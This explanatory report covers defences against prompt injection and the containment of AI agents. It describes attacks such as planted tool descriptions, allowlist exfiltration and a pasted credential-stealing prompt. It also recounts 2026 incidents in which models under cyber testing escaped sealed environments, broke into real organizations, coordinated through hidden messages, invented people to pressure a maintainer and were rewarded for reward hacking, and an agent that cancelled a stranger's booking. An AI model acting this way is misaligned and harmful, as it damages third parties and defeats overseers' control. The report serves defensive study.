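Most defenses rely on the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognize malicious text. Others are built on the assumption that some malicious text will get through, and they limit what it can do. Microsoft's FIDES does this by controlling where information may flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the defense of this second kind that other researchers have examined most closely.

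CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to find the latest lab report in her inbox and send a summary to her colleague Dr. Weber.

1. The first model sees the doctor's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program that finds the report, has it summarized and sends the summary to Dr. Weber.
2. The second model reads the report and writes the summary. It has no tools.
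3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can check a set of rules before each use of a tool.

If the report contains a hidden instruction to send patient records to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but can only write a bad summary. The first model never received the instruction, and its program has no step for contacting a stranger.

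*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Retrieved text can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which of the planned steps the software takes, for example if the program alerts the ward whenever a result is abnormal. It can also corrupt the data that passes through those steps, which is why CaMeL has the additional rules. A false summary sent to the right doctor, for example, would satisfy the guarantee but could still hurt a patient.

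CaMeL's main drawback is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. The first model has to write its program before the email is read, so it needs to be told in advance what form each tool's results will take. CaMeL also can't handle some requests, such as "Do whatever Dr. Weber's email asks", because it forbids the assistant from taking instructions from retrieved text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialist agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 67 percent of tasks on a different benchmark. They attribute many of the failures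 to a policy that treats all outside text as equally risky, and they suggest relaxing it for harmless actions such as listing calendar events. They also note that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, which makes the assistant slower and more expensive.

On a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. Almost all of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks worked on Fable 5 only 1.5 percent of the time and never on GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. They point to larger tests in which every leading model failed sometimes. On the newer benchmark that Anthropic uses, attackers got past GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8 percent of the time. Against the attacks Peters-Gill's team used, a company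 using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would give up a noticeable share of its completed work to prevent attacks that were already failing, so the case for using CaMeL with a strong model depends on stronger attacks.

The remaining 0.2 percent arose because when one agent passes retrieved text to another as part of a request, the second agent treats it as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source has some user request that breaks the guarantee, even if every agent has CaMeL. Their fix sends instructions and retrieved data between agents separately. No attack in the test got past it, but it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined addresses a similar problem.

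Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL may leak secrets through covert channels. A secret can affect how long CaMeL's program runs or how many times it repeats a step, and an observer may be able to see either. CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it offers little protection if someone persuades a user to paste in a malicious request.

### Can training solve it?

OpenAI is trying to make the model itself resistant to attacks. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that finds weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wide release. The argument for automation is that people can't keep up with the number of attacks that need testing, whereas an automated attacker can improve along with the models it attacks. If this works well enough, users get protection without the drop in completed tasks that CaMeL causes.

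In the browser test, the attack success rate without extra safeguards fell from 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 3.7 percent for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios.

But Anthropic got that zero with a product setting called auto mode, which adds one check on incoming text and another on the actions the model is about to take. Without those checks, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The checks also cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 from 71 scenarios to none, so they can make up for a model that is much easier to attack. Even if real attackers behaved like the test's, zero successes in 129 trials wouldn't rule out a real failure rate of around 2 percent.

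According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". Dziemian and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken defenses that looked perfect on older tests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a small failure rate is good enough.

For a company deciding whether to use an assistant, it may well be. Companies employ people even though people also fall for fraudulent emails. The comparison is weaker when many people use the same model, because a text that works on one copy is likely to work on others. A swindler has to deceive each employee separately, but Anthropic warns that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

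## What does access to tools add, and what do sandboxes hold back?

An instruction hidden in a web page can make a chatbot write something false. If the model can also send email or run programs, such an instruction can make it forward or delete a confidential file. Qi and colleagues draw this contrast between chat systems and agents, and add that a small mistake early in an agent's work can grow into a serious one over later steps. Even without an attack, a careless request from the user can be enough to cause this.

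### How a tool call works

A language model writes text, and other software acts on some of it. The model can't open a file or send a message by itself. Suppose the hospital in Magdeburg connects its model to the appointment system, and a doctor asks the model to move a patient to Thursday.

1. The software around the model adds a list of available tools to the model's input. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and the format that a request must follow.
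2. The model writes a request in that format, with the name of the tool, the patient's number and the new date.
3. The software reads the request, decides whether to carry it out, and contacts the appointment system using the doctor's login.
4. The appointment system's reply goes into the model's input as more text. The model then answers the doctor or writes another request.

In the third step, the model's text turns into an action. The appointment system receives a valid login and treats the request as the doctor's own. If her login also lets her cancel appointments or open records, the model can do those things too, unless the software in between blocks them. That software is a good place to set limits, because they work there even when the model misjudges the situation.

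Many products connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard described in *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that the model trusts a tool's description, so whoever writes the description can steer the model. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP. It also quotes the MCP specification, which states that the protocol can't enforce user consent or tool safety, so the developers of the software on either side of the connection have to do that. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), keeps the usual requirements, such as checking who is asking and what they may do, but warns that these don't adequately address the new risks from agents.

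### Three products, three enclosures

In May 2026, Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in three of its products. The figures are the company's own, but several are unflattering, and the company describes failures it could have kept private.

Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the chance, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. If the chance of a failure falls to a tenth of what it was while the possible damage grows twentyfold, the expected damage doubles.

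Containment limits the damage from a failure, whether an attacker, the user or the model itself caused it. For example, a password can't leak from a sandbox that never contained it.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Anyone using the chatbot | Software developers | Office workers |
| Where Claude's code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | A sandbox on the user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
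| What that code can reach | Files belonging to the current session | Files on the computer for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | The folder the user has shared and an allowlist of destinations |
| What the user must judge | Nothing about individual commands | Whether a command that needs an exception is safe | Which folder to share and which connectors to add |

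Claude.ai uses a container, a lighter kind of sandbox than a virtual machine, that disappears when the session ends and has no access to the user's computer. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own servers and keep customers away from each other's data, a long-standing concern for companies that rent out computing. As a result, Claude has no lasting workspace and can't edit the user's files in place, though the user can still connect it to outside services.

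Claude Code needs to work on the developer's own files to be of much use. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed one, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks.

The 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If only one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't give it. The company's explanation is still believable, because anyone who answers dozens of requests a day and almost never has a reason to refuse will find it hard to keep reading them.

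Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude could work inside it without asking, and permission requests fell by 84 percent. The remaining requests are no easier to judge, but the developer has more time to read them. Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, and interrupted it more often while it was working. Supervising Claude this way depends on noticing when something has gone wrong, which becomes harder as the commands get longer and do more.

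A permission request also cannot prevent anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on settings in a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust that project. Anthropic fixed each one by making the software wait for the user's answer.

Office workers can't be expected to judge programmers' commands, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary. The virtual machine can access only the folder that the user has shared, and the user's passwords stay outside it. Claude's access to the folder can be read-only, full, or limited to changes without deletions, so Anthropic also restricts what Claude may do inside the boundary.

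In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the part of the agent that decides what to do next onto the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the connectors that users install on their own machines, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the user's computer.

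Anthropic judges that moving the deciding part out of the virtual machine made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks Claude's code can reach. That seems right for the code, but a connector outside the virtual machine has whatever access the computer gives it, and Anthropic lets a company's administrators decide which connectors to allow. The first version of Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine, but only part of the later version does, so an administrator who approved Cowork on that basis would need to review the approval.

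### When the user pastes in the attack

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by sending an employee an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup instructions and an instruction to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times.

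The attack succeeded in 96 percent of runs, compared with well under 1 percent of single attempts in Anthropic's published injection tests of its recent models. The rate was higher because Anthropic's defenses in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and in this exercise the harmful instruction came from the user and so appeared to be what the user wanted. The exercise tested only one prompt. With 25 runs, the true success rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 80 percent to almost 100, and the result is very little evidence of how Claude would respond to a clumsier prompt.

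Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Some would have, but a careful one might have questioned why setting up a project required sending passwords out of the company. It would be reasonable to want the same caution from a model.

Anthropic recommends blocking unapproved outgoing traffic and keeping credential files out of the agent's reach, and either measure would have prevented this theft. Its account doesn't specify which of Claude Code's protections were on during the exercise. The ordinary sandbox lets Claude read files widely but blocks network access by default. It therefore protects against this theft mainly by preventing Claude from sending the credentials out, and a user who grants a network exception can make that possible again.

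After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, Anthropic's internal chat, to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so they could retrieve the prompt. The company added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### What an allowlist permits

Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic's own service, so the company put that service on the allowlist. An outside researcher then showed that a planted file in the shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The filter on outgoing traffic let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic wrote that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox had worked perfectly.

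Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places. It now recommends treating each entry as a grant of capability, because permitting a destination permits everything that the destination will do for whoever contacts it. If *F(d)* stands for all the functions that destination *d* offers, an allowlist of *n* destinations permits

*F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ)*.

The number of entries on an allowlist is a poor measure of how strict it is. A list of ten weather services may permit less than a list with a single file-storage service. An assessment of an allowlist can also go out of date without anyone at the customer's company changing the list, because a listed service may add features.

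Microsoft made the same mistake in the EchoLeak case. Both companies had allowlisted one of their own services, which is easy to do without much thought.

Anthropic fixed this by adding another filter inside the virtual machine. The earlier rule checked only a request's destination. The new filter also checks that a request to Anthropic's service carries the token issued for that session, so a request made with an attacker's key now fails. The filter has to sit inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks just like one from any other customer.

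This works well because Anthropic runs the service and issues the tokens. A company that lets Claude contact a public code-sharing site would need a similar rule for that site, and would have to work out itself which of the site's functions could be used to send data out. Although Anthropic wrote the new filter itself, the more general lesson it draws from the episode is that the filter it had written before failed while the well-tested components it took from elsewhere held up.

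### Tools that change after approval

Someone who installs a tool on their own computer can read its code and keep to one version, so they know it will stay the same. The owner of a tool that runs on somebody else's server can change what it does at any time, including after a user has decided to trust it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the remote tools in its own directory, and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and to try them with fake data first.

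A connector for Postmark, a service that delivers email for businesses, showed in September 2025 that the safety of installed tools depends on the habits of the people who install them. Someone with no link to the company had published the connector as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public software library. According to Postmark, the impersonator built trust over 15 versions, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

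The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the security company Koi noticed the change, which took a single line of code. People had been downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi's figure of 1,500 compromised installations a week is probably too high, because automated systems account for many such downloads and the earlier versions were harmless. The developer deleted the package, but organizations that had already installed it remained affected, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. If the tool had run on a remote server, shutting down that server would have stopped the copying for everyone.

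Users who had read the code and stayed on an earlier version would have been safe, but would have missed any real fixes. A strict allowlist might not have helped, because an email tool must be able to contact an email service, and it can add a hidden recipient without contacting any other service.

The trial with fake data can also miss an attack if it is too short. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a tool, hosted mostly remotely, offered to tidy and summarize text. It behaved normally for the first few uses, then gave the model a new description that told it to look for passwords and hide this from the user. One GitHub account proposed adding the tool to unrelated software projects 23 times in 74 minutes on August 10, 2026. No project had merged any of the proposals when Fogel reviewed them, so the case is good evidence of what a remote tool can do but no evidence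 of theft.

Fogel recommends that the software record a fingerprint of a tool's description when the user approves it, like the hash a device uses to check an update. If the description changes, the software should ask for approval again before the tool can influence anything sensitive. This check would have exposed the tool in his investigation, but it would miss a tool that changed its behavior and kept its description, as an email connector easily could. It would also send more permission requests to users, who already approve 93 percent of them according to Anthropic's figures.

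### A place on a waiting list

In April 2026, a Melbourne man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his pilates classes, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report. He was using Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an AI model tasks through a chat app. The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a full class.

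The agent tried cancelling the first person's place on the list, and the gym's system accepted the cancellation, moving Andrew from fourth to third. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he asked the agent to put the other customer back, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". He later had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

ABC News published the story on August 10. It depends on Andrew's account and the agent's messages to him. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious, and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to speak to the BBC. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, published advice the day after ABC's report, but its statement repeats ABC's claims without independently confirming them (ASD, 2026).

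Even so, nothing in the story is technically surprising. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. DJI's servers for its robot vacuums had the same gap.

Andrew's agent could have cancelled the stranger's place even from inside the strictest enclosure described so far, a virtual machine with no files, no passwords except his gym login, and an allowlist containing only the gym's booking service. The request would have gone to a permitted destination, over the connection the agent needed to book anything, and the harm would have happened on the gym's computers. Anthropic's improved filter would not have stopped it either, since the account was presumably the right one. A sandbox could have prevented the cancellation only by blocking the gym's service, which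 would also have stopped the agent from making Andrew's bookings.

Containment limits what an agent can reach, but this agent was supposed to reach the gym's booking system. The problem was what it could do there, because the system lacked a check and so let any member cancel anyone's place. Members using the gym's app had probably never noticed, since an app has no reason to offer a button for cancelling other people's places. An agent can bypass the app's buttons and send requests directly to the service. Niusha Shafiabady, of Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had not created the vulnerability and had only found it faster than a human would.

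An owner can narrow an agent's authority in advance. In Anthropic's example, a company can use an agent much more widely if the agent can read a database's records but not change them. A booking agent that could add reservations but not cancel them would not have affected the stranger, though Andrew would have had to cancel his classes himself. This restriction also requires the service to offer and enforce separate permissions for booking and cancelling.

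ASD recommends that people keep agents to low-risk tasks and review and approve what they do, particularly when other users or outside services may be involved. Requiring approval only for actions that affect other people is sensible because it produces fewer requests than requiring it for everything, but each request has to make the consequence clear. If Andrew thought the reservation was his own, "Cancel reservation 4417?" would have looked harmless to him. In fact, the agent described the cancellation as a test and told him about it afterwards.

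The model might also refuse. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually reject this kind of behavior. Anthropic also has a second model automatically check Claude Code's actions. It catches about 83 percent of "overeager" actions before they happen and wrongly blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands. About one overeager action in six still gets through, so Anthropic uses the check inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. A sandbox does not prevent a harm like the one at the gym, so the second model's error rate matters much more in such cases.

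The gym's supplier was in a better position than any of them to protect members. A single check that a reservation belongs to the person cancelling it would stop any agent from cancelling another member's reservation, whichever model the agent used and however carelessly its owner had set it up.

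## What happened when AI laboratories relied on sealed test environments?

Before AI laboratories release a model, they ask it to break into computers to find out how much it could help a criminal. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of text, called the flag. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop customers from using the model for hacking, because the filters would hide what it can do.

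When a laboratory tests a model with its filters off, the sealed test environment is the main protection for everyone outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached the internet during tests meant to have no internet access, and had broken into other organizations' computers.

### A connection nobody had checked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises run with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the connection at the time.

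Both companies had evidently thought about the internet connection, the most obvious channel, but neither had tested whether it was closed.

Three models then broke into real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared a name with a real one. In four separate runs it broke into the real company's systems, where it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
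- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package ran on 15 real computers, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice machine, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

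The second incident was probably less serious than it sounds, because Anthropic later concluded that all 15 computers belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. PyPI's own security systems detected and removed the package within an hour, though PyPI had no way of knowing that it came from a test.

Anthropic looked for incidents like these only because OpenAI had disclosed one on July 21. It began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

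Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were affected, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often Claude attacks real companies when it has the chance, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, including those in which it had no reason to look beyond its practice machine.

The review also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts that included it, and the company came across them while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In the incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice machine. The model recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and it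 tried seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine, changed some settings and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them presumably from ordinary training and testing. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that similar break-ins were not numerous, but it depends on automated reviewers, and an earlier automated search had missed one.

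### The one permitted service

OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called it "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages. Models under test need these packages for ordinary programming work. OpenAI supplied them through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory fetched packages from the public internet and kept copies, so that the models wouldn't have to go online themselves.

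Artifactory therefore needed its own connection. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, because they expected to find material there about the test they were taking. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack.

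Applying Lampson's rule about what a confined program may call would have exposed this weak point. Artifactory was not itself confined, so OpenAI was in effect trusting it to do nothing except deliver packages. The case is worse than the allowlist failure in Anthropic's Cowork because a flaw adds functions that even the manufacturer doesn't know about, so nobody could have listed them in advance.

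In a technical report published in August, OpenAI gave the dates, which show that the problem had started well before July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents in Artifactory |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
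| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that there is no need to stop the run |
| July 4–6 | Artifactory stops working under heavy use by agents. Staff discover that agents had gained administrator control, and they rebuild it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
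| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| July 19 | Another monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |

The July 19 alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after the first internal observation. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signs. In July, the people in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages agents were leaving for one another.

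When staff rebuilt the service, they removed a shared password, blocked the routes they knew agents had misused, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. These failures made the repair look successful, and it had worked for the known routes, but they couldn't reveal a route that staff had missed. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the new version came online.

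Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and stopped it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

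The agents obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a few exposed accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The isolation between agents failed at the same time. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, intending to cut it off from the other agents and the internet, but all the agents shared Artifactory, where one could leave a note that another could find. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated this way, about 700 of which later took part in the attack. Storing information where someone else can read it later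 was among the first leaks on Lampson's list.

### When the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, published its *Incident Report* on August 4. The report is a useful comparison with tests that were supposed to be sealed, because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

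In 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations without AISI's authorization. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on an alert person.

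AISI's monitoring flagged the activity on July 28 because one agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, a much faster response than in the other cases, though AISI points out that its monitoring was for general security and was not designed to watch the test as it ran.

| Tests | What the testers believed | What was connected | Delay | Who noticed | Known harm |
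|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents from April onward | No internet access | The open internet | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Three organizations breached |
| Anthropic, January | No internet access | The open internet | About seven months | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | An outside machine breached, one person's data read |
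| OpenAI, May to July | Only software packages could get through | A package service with its own internet connection | Nearly eight weeks from first observation to the link with Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face breached, private code and data copied |
| AISI, July | Internet access was on | The open internet | Three days | AISI | None found |

Most of the alarms came from side effects. Artifactory broke down, an agent chose a conspicuous way of hiding its traffic, and a monitoring tool detected strange requests inside OpenAI. An internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in May, but its warning had no effect. A less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed for longer, as Claude did at Anthropic's partner.

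The testers had also done more to protect their own systems than other people's. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Anthropic ran its tests on computers with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. These barriers seem to have worked, but they did not protect companies elsewhere on the internet. At OpenAI, agents also gained control of parts of the company's research infrastructure.

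AISI said it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. Carmakers had similarly kept designing for an unconnected car after cars went online, but in AISI's case the models became more capable while their internet access stayed the same.

### Faulty configuration

The laboratories first attributed these incidents mainly to failures of equipment and procedure. On July 30, Anthropic wrote that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend).

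All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, and Claude reached the internet through an open connection without having to bypass any barrier. Anthropic still believes that sealing the environments would have prevented all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. If the configuration was wrong, there was little else to prevent an incident.

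The false claim that Claude could not reach the internet may have contributed to the harm, because it gave Claude a reason to regard whatever it reached as part of the exercise. Realistic exercises are full of plausible companies and websites, so a real company would not necessarily look different. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic has since asked its partners to phrase such limits as instructions and to verify that the environment is sealed before each test.

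Configuration explains much less about AISI's case. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and agents still tried to deceive real people. AISI found mistakes in the set-up, including a faulty prompt that made the task appear to have no permitted solution in some runs. But it saw the same behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Flawed software

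OpenAI's first statements emphasized the unknown flaw in Artifactory. This is a natural way to describe the incident, because nobody had left a direct connection open in the environment by mistake. It also makes the incident look like bad luck, since no customer can fix a flaw that neither it nor the manufacturer knows about.

The later technical report weakens that account. The agents exploited several flaws in Artifactory between May and July, so fixing any one of them would probably only have delayed the escape. OpenAI had also deliberately given many workloads the same password and kept a test running after tracing an alert to that test. A single unknown flaw could have surprised anyone in May, but by July OpenAI had already found agents in control of Artifactory and still let tests resume with the same kind of access.

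The flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they were searching for weaknesses. They did so because they were trying to pass a test. Ordinary programs use package services all day without searching them for weaknesses, and the flaws would have mattered far less if the agents had done the same.

### Models willing to cross limits

Some tasks in ExploitGym may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

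This figure supports criticism of both the test and the models. An impossible task is a defect in the test, and a better test would have produced less of this behavior. But an agent can report that it can't do a task, which would have been the right response here. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack on Hugging Face as outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents.

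That investigation is the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but it was limited. METR took no payment, but its team had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from the report. There was so much to read that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR did not examine how the models had come to behave this way.

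Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, so a model that cheats successfully is rewarded too, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI searched its own training records and found cases in which models had got around a restriction and been rewarded for it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the model probed systems it was not supposed to touch more often as training continued.

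Anthropic tested this explanation by deliberately training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 training environments known to allow cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reported, this model attacked the simulated company in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison ever did. All the models faced the same scenario, so the difference must lie in the models, and this is the strongest evidence that training matters. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's model went wrong for the same reason. The simulation also made the break-ins easy on purpose, to measure willingness rather than skill.

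A model's instructions and surrounding software can also greatly change how dangerous it is. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated its tests with the system prompt and software that its customers get, and the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of what it had been.

By late summer, both companies were placing more of the blame on the models. OpenAI's August report calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Anthropic's August post identifies an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic concluded that a configuration error had exposed a second failure,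 in the model's behavior.

This change is more believable because it went against the companies' interests, since a developer would rather blame a partner's network settings than the product it sells. The evidence also seems to support it. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but a model that stopped at the first real company would also have prevented most of the harm. AISI could not have closed a connection without changing its test, so prevention there depended more on the model's behavior and AISI's instructions.

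### How three Claude models responded to signs that the targets were real

The three models in Anthropic's July report responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The research model, the newest, realized that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident.

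The warning turned out to be justified. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted each model from a chosen point in the transcripts, sometimes after changing a detail, and counted what it did next. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, the research model stopped again within 10 actions in only 5.5 percent of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

How worrying this is depends on whether the model's chance of stopping is independent of its earlier decisions, which Anthropic could not determine. If the model has an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every 10 actions, the chance that it is still going after *k* such stretches is 0.945ᵏ, which falls below one half after 13 stretches, or 130 actions. It would eventually stop, but that could take many actions. If the model instead tends to stick with its earlier decisions, the chance of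 stopping doesn't accumulate in this way and it might never stop.

The research model did at least seem reluctant. In some replays, Anthropic added an instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In those replays, it always stopped within four turns of discovering that its practice machine was gone. The original prompt had not offered this option, so here too it is hard to separate the model's behavior from the set-up.

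Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It already accepted that the company was real, and in 75 percent of its answers to a later question it said it was authorized to be there. It apparently assumed that the organizers had arranged this with the company. In the unmodified replays, it went on to interact with the company's systems about 69 percent of the time. A record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23 percent, and those interactions were mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator lowered it to zero.

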